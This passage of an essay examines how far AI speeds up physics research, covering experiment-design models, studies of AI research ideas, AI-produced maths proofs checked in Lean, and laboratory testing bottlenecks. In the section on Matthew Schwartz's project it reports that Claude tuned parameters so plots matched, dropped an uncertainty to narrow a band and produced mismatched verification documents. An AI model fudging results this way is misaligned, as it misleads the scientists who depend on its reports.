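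Language models have begun to do some of this design work too. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) describes one, developed by Sören Arlt of the University of Tübingen and colleagues, that generates blueprints for whole classes of quantum-optics experiments. A search program usually finds an arrangement for one problem and has to search again for a slightly larger version, whereas a general blueprint covers all sizes. Some of the working designs were previously unknown. According to the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*, people can understand the solutions and apply them to new problems, which is not true of every machine-made design.

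### When nobody knows the law in advance

If physicists don't know the law that governs what they are studying, they can't use a simulation to filter proposed experiments, so the model has to decide where to look. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested how well two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, do this.

The models had to discover an equation from simulated measurements. They could set three inputs, one of which had no effect. As the second input increased, the output fell smoothly, except for a peak that covered 7 percent of the range. The models started with four measurements, all outside the peak. In each of 12 rounds, they could propose up to three equations and choose two new points to measure. Cang ran 32 trials, with the peak in a different place each time.

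| Method of choosing measurements | Trials that reached the peak |
|---|---|
| Always measuring the middle of the widest gap | 32 of 32 |
| Choosing at random | 82 percent expected |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 |

Claude found the right equation in 7 trials, and GPT found it in none. Both models chose worse measurements than random selection would have.

GPT mostly measured where its leading equations disagreed, which is normally good scientific practice and close to the principle behind QUANTA. But those equations were all smooth curves that agreed in the region with the hidden peak, so GPT kept collecting data to separate nearly identical wrong answers. Claude explored more widely but mostly chose whole numbers, and it found none of the nine peaks that lay between them.

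The models did much better after a good measurement. In a larger set of trials, Claude solved all ten in which it measured at least three different positions inside the peak, so it could explain the surprise once it had found it. A physicist might fix much of the problem by telling the model to spread its early measurements across the range.

The experiment has limits. Cang tested only one type of hidden feature, the models could not run code, and the method that always found the peak was set up in advance to vary the right input. Random sampling would find the peak but could not produce an equation for it. Still, the result is a useful warning about hit rates, because a model can make a choice that is sensible by its own criteria in every round and miss the discovery.

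### Do good ideas stay good?

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University ran the most careful comparison so far of AI and human ideas. The ideas were for experiments in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced language models, so they needed no laboratory. 49 researchers wrote one idea each, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Si and colleagues put all the ideas into a similar style, and 79 expert reviewers scored them without knowing which came from the AI.

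On average, the reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance. Only about 200 of the AI's 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct, so asking for more proposals soon stopped producing new ones.

In a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea; 24 of the ideas came from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

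The AI's ideas lost their advantage when their average overall score fell from about 5.4 to 3.4, while the score for human ideas fell only from about 4.6 to 4.0. The AI's scores for novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness also fell significantly more than the human scores. With 43 projects, the small human lead at the end could easily be due to chance. The larger fall in the AI's scores is a firmer result, and it suggests that the AI's ideas had looked better than they were.

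This weakens several of the encouraging findings above. Experts are apparently poor at predicting how an untested proposal will turn out, and language models, such as those that judge Co-Scientist's tournament, may be no better. A physicist who picks the proposals that look most original may therefore fill her instrument time with ideas that disappoint.

However, the AI in these studies dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger. The Stanford studies also scored the average idea, but a laboratory needs only a few good ideas and can discard the rest. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison in experimental physics with recent models, and I would put more weight on such a study than on any number of individual success stories.

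### Who discovered the enzymes?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the dispute in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

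Claude might have noticed something the group had missed, or it might have restated what the group already believed. It was also hard to tell which had happened with Penadés, whose 2023 paper supplied most of the answer, but in that case the researchers recorded what they had given the system. In ordinary use, a scientist may discuss a problem with a model for months, adding data and hunches, which makes it hard to separate the scientist's contribution from the model's.

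To test whether the model could reach the idea on its own, researchers could ask it the same question many times without the group's unpublished findings. If it proposed the enzyme system only when given those findings, most of the credit would belong to the Copenhagen group. The test would also have to count wrong proposals, because a model that suggests a hundred systems will sometimes name a real one by chance.

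## Does AI help physicists understand and find new theory?

Physicists in the research loop also use AI to explain physics. This can mean teaching them a theory that other people already understand, deriving a result from a known theory, or proposing a new theory. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others, and each task helps the research in a different way.

Learning from AI makes physicists better at their own part of the work. A physicist studying a puzzling material might need statistics she never learned, and an hour of asking a model questions could replace a week with a textbook. But the gain is limited because teaching can only bring people up to what the best-informed specialists already know. Beginners also risk being misled, since they can't easily tell a wrong explanation from a right one.

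Derivation connects a theory to measurable quantities. An explanation of a material's behaviour, for example, is of little use in the laboratory until someone works out how the current through it should vary with frequency. Faster derivation produces more predictions to test and lets physicists discard theories that contradict existing data.

A new theory can change which questions are worth asking. This matters most for a singularity, because ideas get harder to find within an existing field, and a theory that opens a new field can offset that. The evidence that AI helps physicists find such theories is also the weakest, and most of the good evidence concerns derivation.

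### A physicist supervises Claude

In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, tried to produce a research paper by instructing Claude Opus 4.5 and doing none of the calculations himself. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account.

The problem came from particle physics. When electrons and positrons collide, particles spray out, and a number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, should predict how often each value occurs. Physicists usually calculate this as a series of ever smaller corrections, but the series fails near a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder.

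Near the kink, the corrections behave roughly like powers of αL², where α is the strength of the force and L is a logarithm that grows as one approaches the kink. If α is 0.12, then αL² is 0.12 when L is 1, and each correction is much smaller than the one before, but when L is 3, αL² is 1.08 and the corrections stop shrinking. Physicists address this with resummation, which adds up the largest terms of the whole infinite series at once.

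Schwartz chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and so check every step. He compared it to a project for a second-year graduate student. He first asked the leading models for the entire paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then broke the work into 102 tasks with the help of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and had Claude write up each task in a file it could consult later. He allowed himself to type instructions and pass on output from GPT and Gemini, but not to edit files or paste in his own calculations.

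Claude's first pass through the tasks took about two and a half hours. By the end of the third day it had written a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots, and the theory agreed well with simulations.

When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match. In a later plot, it left out one source of uncertainty because including it made the band look too wide, and then smoothed the curve. When asked to verify its formulas, it produced documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

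The worst error was in the factorization formula, on which all the later results depended. This formula splits the calculation into separate parts for the initial hard collision, the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy radiation around them. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The result looked natural, and even Schwartz missed the mistake at first. He spent hours confirming what was wrong. After he explained the problem in two sentences, Claude derived the missing piece and redid the calculations.

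Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work. This caught many errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But all three models missed the same terms in a few places, so their agreement did not guarantee that a result was right.

The project took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. He calls this a tenfold acceleration, although his figures for working alone imply a speedup of about 6.5 to 11 times. These comparisons rely on one person's untested estimates.

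Claude had a draft three days into the two-week project, and he spent most of the other eleven days finding and correcting its mistakes. If Claude had produced the same draft instantly, the project would have been only 1.27 times as fast. Fewer mistakes could have saved much more time, so accuracy now matters more than speed in this kind of work.

Schwartz concludes that language models can greatly speed up experts but cannot yet do original theoretical physics on their own. He thinks they lack taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are likely to lead somewhere, rather than creativity. He estimates by "blunt extrapolation" that they would reach the level of a PhD graduate or a postdoc around March 2027. That estimate rests on only two earlier milestones, but models have already improved a good deal since Opus 4.5.

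The need for expert supervision could become a problem. Schwartz can spot a suspicious formula because he has done such calculations for decades, and he acknowledges that the routine work he gave Claude is one of the main ways students learn. If they stop doing it, fewer people will be able to supervise the models in twenty years. This would matter less if models no longer needed supervision by then.

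### A problem with a known recipe

Less than a year later, Anthropic solved a problem that looked harder, with less guidance. The problem came from a challenge to AI companies posted on 4 Gravitons, a physics blog whose author used to study scattering amplitudes. These are formulas that give the probabilities of different outcomes when particles collide. Physicists calculate them to a certain number of "loops", and each extra loop makes the answer more precise but multiplies the work.

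He suggested several unsolved problems. One was to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Another was to find out whether a theory of gravity called N=8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven loops. He thought these would need either far more computing power than academics have or a new technique that avoids the need for it.

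Staff at Anthropic read the post and solved one of the problems without using an unreleased model. In *It Got to My Field*, the blogger 4gravitons puts the cost at about $1,000, with at least 90 percent of the computing bill going to the language model and the rest to the calculation itself. But the problem turned out not to need a new technique, since physicists had refined a clear recipe for it over several papers. Another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

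(Anthropic paid him to write about the result for its own site. He says that he kept control of his opinions and had no reason to doubt the company's account, but he did not see the model's logs.)

His judgement seems fair. Following a long and difficult recipe without much supervision is valuable, and theoretical physics has many unfinished calculations of this kind. He suggests that AI can probably solve a problem that a physicist can't solve but thinks a better programmer or someone from another field could. He excludes quantum gravity because he thinks it depends on which unwelcome assumptions physicists are willing to accept, and technical skill won't settle that.

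He also warns against treating current models as the limit. He doubts that Anthropic could have done this six months earlier, and thinks anyone who expects the improvement to stop has to argue for that view.

### What happens without a laboratory

Mathematics shows what AI can do when nobody has to wait for a measurement. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. They kept their answers encrypted for a short time while other people tried the questions on AI systems, so a model couldn't simply look up a proof, although people still chose the questions.

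By the autumn, AI companies were claiming to have solved some of the most famous open problems in the subject. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity or "blow-up", which is unrelated to a technological singularity.

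According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the answer is yes for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force, which is one of the versions the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Staff chose the problem and gave groups of agents different versions of it. After some agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and passed the most useful ideas between groups. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing for Navier–Stokes would cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

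The result also caused a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI was tipped off about their approach. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. First Proof encrypted its answers to avoid this kind of uncertainty.

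#### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians trust these results mostly because of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that every step follows from basic logical rules. It doesn't matter if the AI generates thousands of bad arguments before finding a proof, because the kernel rejects any with a gap.

Even so, Lean confirms only that the code proves whatever statement it contains. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London thinks people should ask about any such proof:

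1. Does the formal statement match the problem that mathematicians care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The code can also differ from the paper published with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof. They argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians may therefore know that the theorem is true without knowing whether the 166-page paper, which they have been struggling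 to read, explains why.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results from an unreleased model. OpenAI warned that those without a Lean proof might contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Counts of the results vary. Torres cites 377, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706.

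This was the position in late November 2026:

| Claim | What people have confirmed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, 8 September) | The Lean code compiles, and mathematicians broadly accept the result | The written proof does not match the code |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, 6 October) | Many have Lean proofs | By 12 November, nobody had put many of the results through Buzzard's tests |
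| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI, 26 October) | Five outside physicists found that the Lean code addresses the right problem | OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, 20 November) | Lean specialists certified both the statement and the proof | There is no written paper |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November) | Nobody outside the team has reported checking it | The team has not released a numerical certificate that the proof needs |

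The Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted any of them. The institute's rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and its proof has had the most thorough checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. A bug in one checker could let a false proof through, but the same bug is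 unlikely to be in all of them.

#### Does this help physics?

The Yang–Mills result is the closest to physics. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but mathematicians had lacked a proof that the theory is consistent without simplifying approximations. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work.

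Witten thinks a solution to the other half of the problem, the mass gap, would be different, because it might shed light on why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons. He guesses that a solution is a long way off. For the existence proof, the AI could build on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, but Witten sees nothing similar for the mass gap. This seems to be the same distinction as in the amplitudes case, between finishing a known programme and starting a new one.

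Producing proofs very quickly may not make physics progress much faster. Physicists accepted Yang–Mills theory decades ago because it passed experimental tests, and they can't learn from a proof whether a newer theory describes the real world.

### Could a model have found special relativity?

People who doubt that AI can find new theory often cite special relativity. Around 1900 most physicists assumed that light travelled through a medium called the ether and that time passed at the same rate for everyone. A language model trained on their papers would have learned to reproduce their arguments. Given an experimental result that conflicted with the ether theory, the model would probably have produced a correction to that theory. In 1905 Einstein rejected universal time and found that he no longer needed the ether.

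The usual reply is that Einstein also worked mostly from published material. He was a patent clerk without a laboratory, and he relied on Maxwell's equations for light and on experiments that other people had done. Hendrik Lorentz had even published the central equations. For an observer moving at speed v, one of them converts a time t and position x into a new time:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

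Here c is the speed of light. Lorentz regarded t′ as a mathematical device, while Einstein took it to be the time that a moving clock really shows. Most of the ideas Einstein needed were already in print, as was also the case when Co-Scientist explained how pieces of bacterial DNA acquire tails.

This reply addresses where the idea could have come from, but a model would also have had to recognise that the idea was right. Lorentz's theory and Einstein's made the same predictions for the experiments of the time, so no measurement could have favoured Einstein's. Einstein's theory was better because it needed fewer assumptions and led to further discoveries, including general relativity ten years later. A research loop that rewarded theories only for matching the data would have scored the two equally.

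A better theory is sometimes less accurate at first. In *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, Dwarkesh Patel points out that Copernicus's Sun-centred model was less accurate than the Earth-centred one it eventually replaced. Copernicus had assumed that the planets move in perfect circles. Patel argues that such theories survive their early failures through a kind of judgement that nobody can describe well enough to train into a machine.

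Human judgement is not reliable either. Kepler thought that the gaps between the six known planets matched the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron. Tao says Kepler found this theory absolutely beautiful, but it was wrong. Kepler found the true shape of the orbits only by working through years of precise observations. Scientists remember cases where good taste was a better guide than the data and tend to forget the beautiful theories that failed, so Patel's examples may make human judgement look better than it is.

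Tao expects the difficulty to shift to choosing between theories. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that he thinks people can now generate thousands of theories for a given problem and have to find ways to evaluate them. Schwartz's complaint about taste is similar. If a thousand theories fit the existing data equally well, a laboratory that can test ten a year needs some other way to choose among them.

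A direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1905, give it the experimental results that puzzled physicists at the time, and see whether it finds special relativity. Success would be strong evidence that models can go beyond the assumptions in their training data, but failure would tell us less, because far less text survives from before 1905 than modern models train on, and the model might be weak for that reason. The experimenters would also have to keep later commentary out of the training data and avoid hints in their prompts, since asking the model whether time passes at the same rate for everyone would give away much of the answer.

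The Riemann proof might also be evidence that AI can find new theory. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude supplied one, it has already done something close to inventing a theory. But it might have combined known techniques on an enormous scale, and nobody yet understands the proof well enough to tell which it did. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which is consistent with both possibilities.

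### Results that nobody can explain

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading ten pages every working day would need about a century to finish them.

Alpöge does not fully understand the proof either. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, but he writes that Claude then "far outpaced me". According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he warned that his own summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, writing that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things" and that work on the hypothesis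 could now begin.

Similarly, physicists on the Yang–Mills committee were satisfied that OpenAI's model had solved the existence problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

A result can be useful without an explanation. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them are now better supported. Engineers can also use a material before anyone knows why it works. Physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986 and still have no agreed theory of them, but companies make wire from them.

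An unexplained result doesn't give researchers a method for the next problem. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the Navier–Stokes equations could give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows, and so better models of turbulence and of lift on aircraft. Knowing only that the equations can blow up doesn't provide those tools. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "doesn't teach us much", although he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

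Some AI output is easier to follow. Schwartz's project produced a factorization formula that fits on a page, and other physicists are already using the resulting paper and comparing its predictions with experimental data. He also describes a paper by his Harvard colleague Andrew Strominger and others, for which an unreleased OpenAI model did a difficult calculation largely by itself. That paper has led to another. In both projects, physicists chose a question whose answer would mean something to them.

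Even in mathematics, Tao considers some of the results announced on 20 November much more "digested" than others. Of the three he ranks, a readable proof about fluids without viscosity is the most digested, the new Navier–Stokes paper comes next, and the Riemann code is the least digested. The Riemann proof may become easier to understand, since Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

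AI can help with the reading as well. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had found problems in it with AI models' help. Finding a flaw is easier than explaining why an argument works, but the episode suggests that the speed at which people read unaided need not be the limit.

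### Must people understand every step?

If physicists have to understand each result before the loop continues, their reading speed limits how fast it can run. Sharing the reading among more physicists helps only up to a point, because someone still has to see how the parts fit together. Better models would then speed up the loop only if they also made their results easier to understand, for example by finding shorter derivations or answering questions about them. Teaching could therefore be the most important kind of explanation. For example, a model that could teach Alpöge his own proof in a week would do more for number theory than one that produced another 17 million lines.

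If physicists don't have to understand the results, the loop can run faster, but they lose much of their ability to steer it. Alpöge could guide Claude at the start because he knew which version of the problem looked promising. Someone who wanted to build on the parts he doesn't understand would have to trust Claude's judgement about where to go next. People could still choose goals, such as a material that carries more current, and reject results that didn't meet them. That might be enough for a chip maker, but it wouldn't help much with a problem like quantum gravity, where physicists disagree about what a good answer would look like.

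Errors are the other danger. If each unread step in a chain of derivations has a 95 percent chance of being right and depends on the one before, a chain of ten steps is right 60 percent of the time, and a chain of twenty only 36 percent. Claude's wrong factorization formula was this kind of error, since everything after it looked reasonable and even the plots came out well.

Lean largely removes this problem in mathematics because it checks every step, however long the chain. It could do the same for the mathematics in a physics derivation, but it can't check whether the physical assumptions are true or whether an approximation suits a particular material. Physicists who don't follow the reasoning have to check those by comparing the derivation's predictions with measurements. They would need to do this every few steps to stop errors from building up, and each comparison would require a new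 experiment if nobody had already taken the right data.

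## Can laboratory testing keep pace with ideas?

If physicists stop following every step of an AI's reasoning, they need more experiments to check its conclusions. Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. The best current evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It draws on about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

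On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Scientists spend part of the time AI saves them checking its output. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Mihai Codreanu as saying that 89 percent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps five and a quarter. Better models may not shrink this share much. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that such models can help with checking but can also produce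 more interconnected material and take researchers into fields they know less well.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, and most said it gave them more insights from other disciplines. Both could be true, since a physicist can borrow a method from chemistry and use it on a very safe question. A shift towards safe questions would raise the share of experiments that succeed, but scientists would learn little from the results.

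The figures warrant caution. Google sells Gemini, and all three lead authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, though one also holds a university post. The team recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented. The scientists also estimated their own savings, which people can get badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

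The backlog is also hard to interpret. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Only about a quarter of the scientists, and nearly a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering, said that physical experiments or data collection held them back. Laboratory work was therefore not the main constraint for most of them, although more of them faced it than before.

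Other sources suggest that AI helps more with desk work than with laboratory work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. The Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences industry group, asked 300 industry leaders where AI was delivering value. According to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54 percent named regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1 percent named the wet lab.

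### Cheap conjectures and expensive refutations

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* explains why the gap between ideas and testing might keep widening. The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by conjecture and refutation, with scientists proposing bold ideas and trying to prove them wrong. AI agents have made conjectures plentiful and fairly cheap, but refuting one still requires equipment, staff and permission to use them. Many scientists already struggle to get time at shared facilities, and a surge in proposals will lengthen the queue.

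The same essay says that most scientists have plenty of ideas and that the challenge is knowing which to pursue, much as Tao said of theories. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank ideas, but a good ranking has to weigh an easy test of a small idea against an expensive test of a big one. The Stanford experiments described earlier, in which highly rated AI ideas disappointed once people carried them out, suggest that ranking ideas well is hard.

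Google DeepMind also has an interest in this conclusion, because it is investing in automated laboratories and asking governments to fund more of them. The argument may still be right, but "testing is the bottleneck" covers several problems, and governments can't solve all of them by spending more.

### Four limits on testing

A test can be slow because the process itself takes time, there are too few instruments, nobody can afford it, or the physicist needs another result before she can choose which test to run. The table shows the extent to which more spending can relax each limit.

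| Limit | Example | What more spending can do |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A sample takes two days to cool | Little, unless someone finds a faster method |
| Number of instruments | Ten samples are waiting for one cryostat | A lot, once there are more cryostats and people to run them |
| Money | The best test costs more than the grant | Pay for the test, though other experiments lose out unless the total budget rises |
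| Sequence | Today's result determines tomorrow's measurement | Something, at a steeply rising cost |

Suppose a project needs N measurements, each of which takes a time t, and the laboratory has m instruments. Suppose also that the measurements come in d rounds, because the results of each round determine what to measure in the next. The project then takes at least as long as the larger of these two times:

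N·t/m and d·t

For example, a physicist might need 120 measurements of one week each, in ten rounds of twelve. The work would take 120 weeks with one cryostat, 30 with four, and 10 with twelve. More than twelve cryostats would save no time, because each round has only twelve measurements. If an AI tool chose experiments so well that three measurements per round were enough, one cryostat could finish in 30 weeks, but twelve would still take 10. To finish in under 10 weeks, the physicist would have to shorten the measurements or use fewer rounds, and a tool that was very good at proposing experiments might reduce the number of rounds needed.

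She could also avoid waiting for each result by running the follow-ups to every possible result in advance. If each round has three possible outcomes that call for different follow-ups, doing two rounds at once would take four sets of measurements instead of two, and doing all ten at once would take 29,524 instead of ten. Spending more money can therefore save some time, but the cost soon becomes prohibitive.

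Limits on time and money can also leave a researcher with nothing to test. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), drawing on a report in Nature, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. It produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which was the opposite of what her laboratory had been considering. When she repeated the request a few weeks later with the deadlines and budget of a PhD, Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

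#### Does a cleverer choice get round the delay?

Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu in Estonia, has modelled how far better choices can compensate for slow tests. In the model described by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, an agent picks one hypothesis at a time. With probability β it finds the most productive one available, and otherwise it picks at random. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the growth equation.) If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

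β + (1 − β)·r

Every test takes the same time however clever the agent is. If 5 percent of hypotheses are productive, an agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds 14.5 percent of the time, so an agent that always chose a productive hypothesis would be only 6.9 times as fast as this one. As productive hypotheses become rarer, that advantage approaches a limit of 10.

Luuk then simulated agents that had to make a series of discoveries, some of which depended on others. An agent that chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were fast, as in software, and in 902 units when each test took a hundred times as long.

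The maximum speedup depends entirely on how well people choose what to test now. If their β were 0.0009, the lowest value Luuk tried, a perfect chooser could be more than a thousand times as fast, but nobody has measured β for physicists. The model also assumes that nobody can invent a quicker test, which is one of the most useful things a clever physicist can do.

Tests sometimes get much cheaper. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But drug development, as Thorstad's figures showed, has become far more expensive. Engineers could redesign sequencing, while a clinical trial needs patients and time. A runaway in physics would require most of the important experiments to get much cheaper, as sequencing did.

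### From one night to fifteen years

Some physics experiments already suit the research loop very well. Logan Wright at Yale described a setup in which a neural network controls the laser pulses that hit rubidium atoms. 72news.ru, citing New Scientist, reports that the setup can do overnight what would take an ordinary laboratory worker a week.

This is possible because the atoms respond so quickly. A rubidium atom excited by a laser typically returns to its lowest energy state in about 26 billionths of a second, so the person changing the settings had been the slow part. Software can change the settings thousands of times overnight and use each result to choose the next pulse.

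The High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, is at the other extreme. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons. CERN's governing council approved the upgrade in 2016. The collider is scheduled to shut down in mid-2026 for the installation, restart in 2030 and run until about 2041. A physicist who proposes a test today that needs data from the full run will wait about fifteen years for the answer.

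Extra money could not have shortened this by much. Engineers have to build and test superconducting magnets, lower them into a tunnel and connect them, and then the detectors have to collect rare events one at a time. Physicists need many events because random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of events, so ten times as much data makes a measurement about 3.2 times as precise.

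That square root also makes good analysis very valuable. Software that makes a measurement twice as precise is worth as much as running the collider for four times as long. In 2019 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations, which run the two largest experiments, forecast that by the end of the upgraded collider's programme they would together detect pairs of Higgs bosons with a statistical significance of about 4 standard deviations. By 2025 they forecast more than 7 from the same number of collisions, partly because machine learning had become better at identifying the particles. Under the square-root rule, an increase from 4 to 7 is equivalent to collecting about three times as much data.

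So AI can speed up even the slowest physics, but it can't do this over and over. An analysis can't extract more information than the detectors record, and once it nears that limit, only more collisions or better detectors will help.

The length of each round matters a good deal to whether a singularity could happen. If each round improved the tools by 1 percent, a decade of one-week rounds, about 520 in all, would make them about 175 times better, while ten one-year rounds would make them about 10 percent better. But even the faster case is steady growth, and a singularity would need rounds to keep getting shorter or percentage improvements to keep getting larger. Table-top experiments leave room for both, at least for a while.

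### Automated laboratories

The most direct way to speed up testing is to automate the laboratory, so that software chooses the experiments and robots run them around the clock. Such laboratories have become very productive at some tasks.

In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that makes quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in a continuous stream. Earlier versions measured the product only after each reaction had finished. The new one keeps changing the mixture as it flows and measures it every half-second. Because the instrument no longer sits idle during reactions, the laboratory collects at least ten times as much data in the same time, even though the chemistry is no faster.

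In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots to find a cheaper way to make a protein. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the production cost fell by 40 percent. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

The laboratory tested all those mixtures in six rounds of about 6,000 each. The robots had almost removed the limit on the number of instruments, but GPT-5 still had to wait for each round's results before designing the next round. A count of experiments per day can therefore greatly overstate how fast a laboratory answers a chain of questions.

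Someone also has to work out what the robots have made, which can take longer than making it. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Months later, other chemists who had re-examined its data argued that none of the 41 compounds was a new material, largely because the software had misread the X-ray patterns used to identify them.

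#### What they cost and what they can't do

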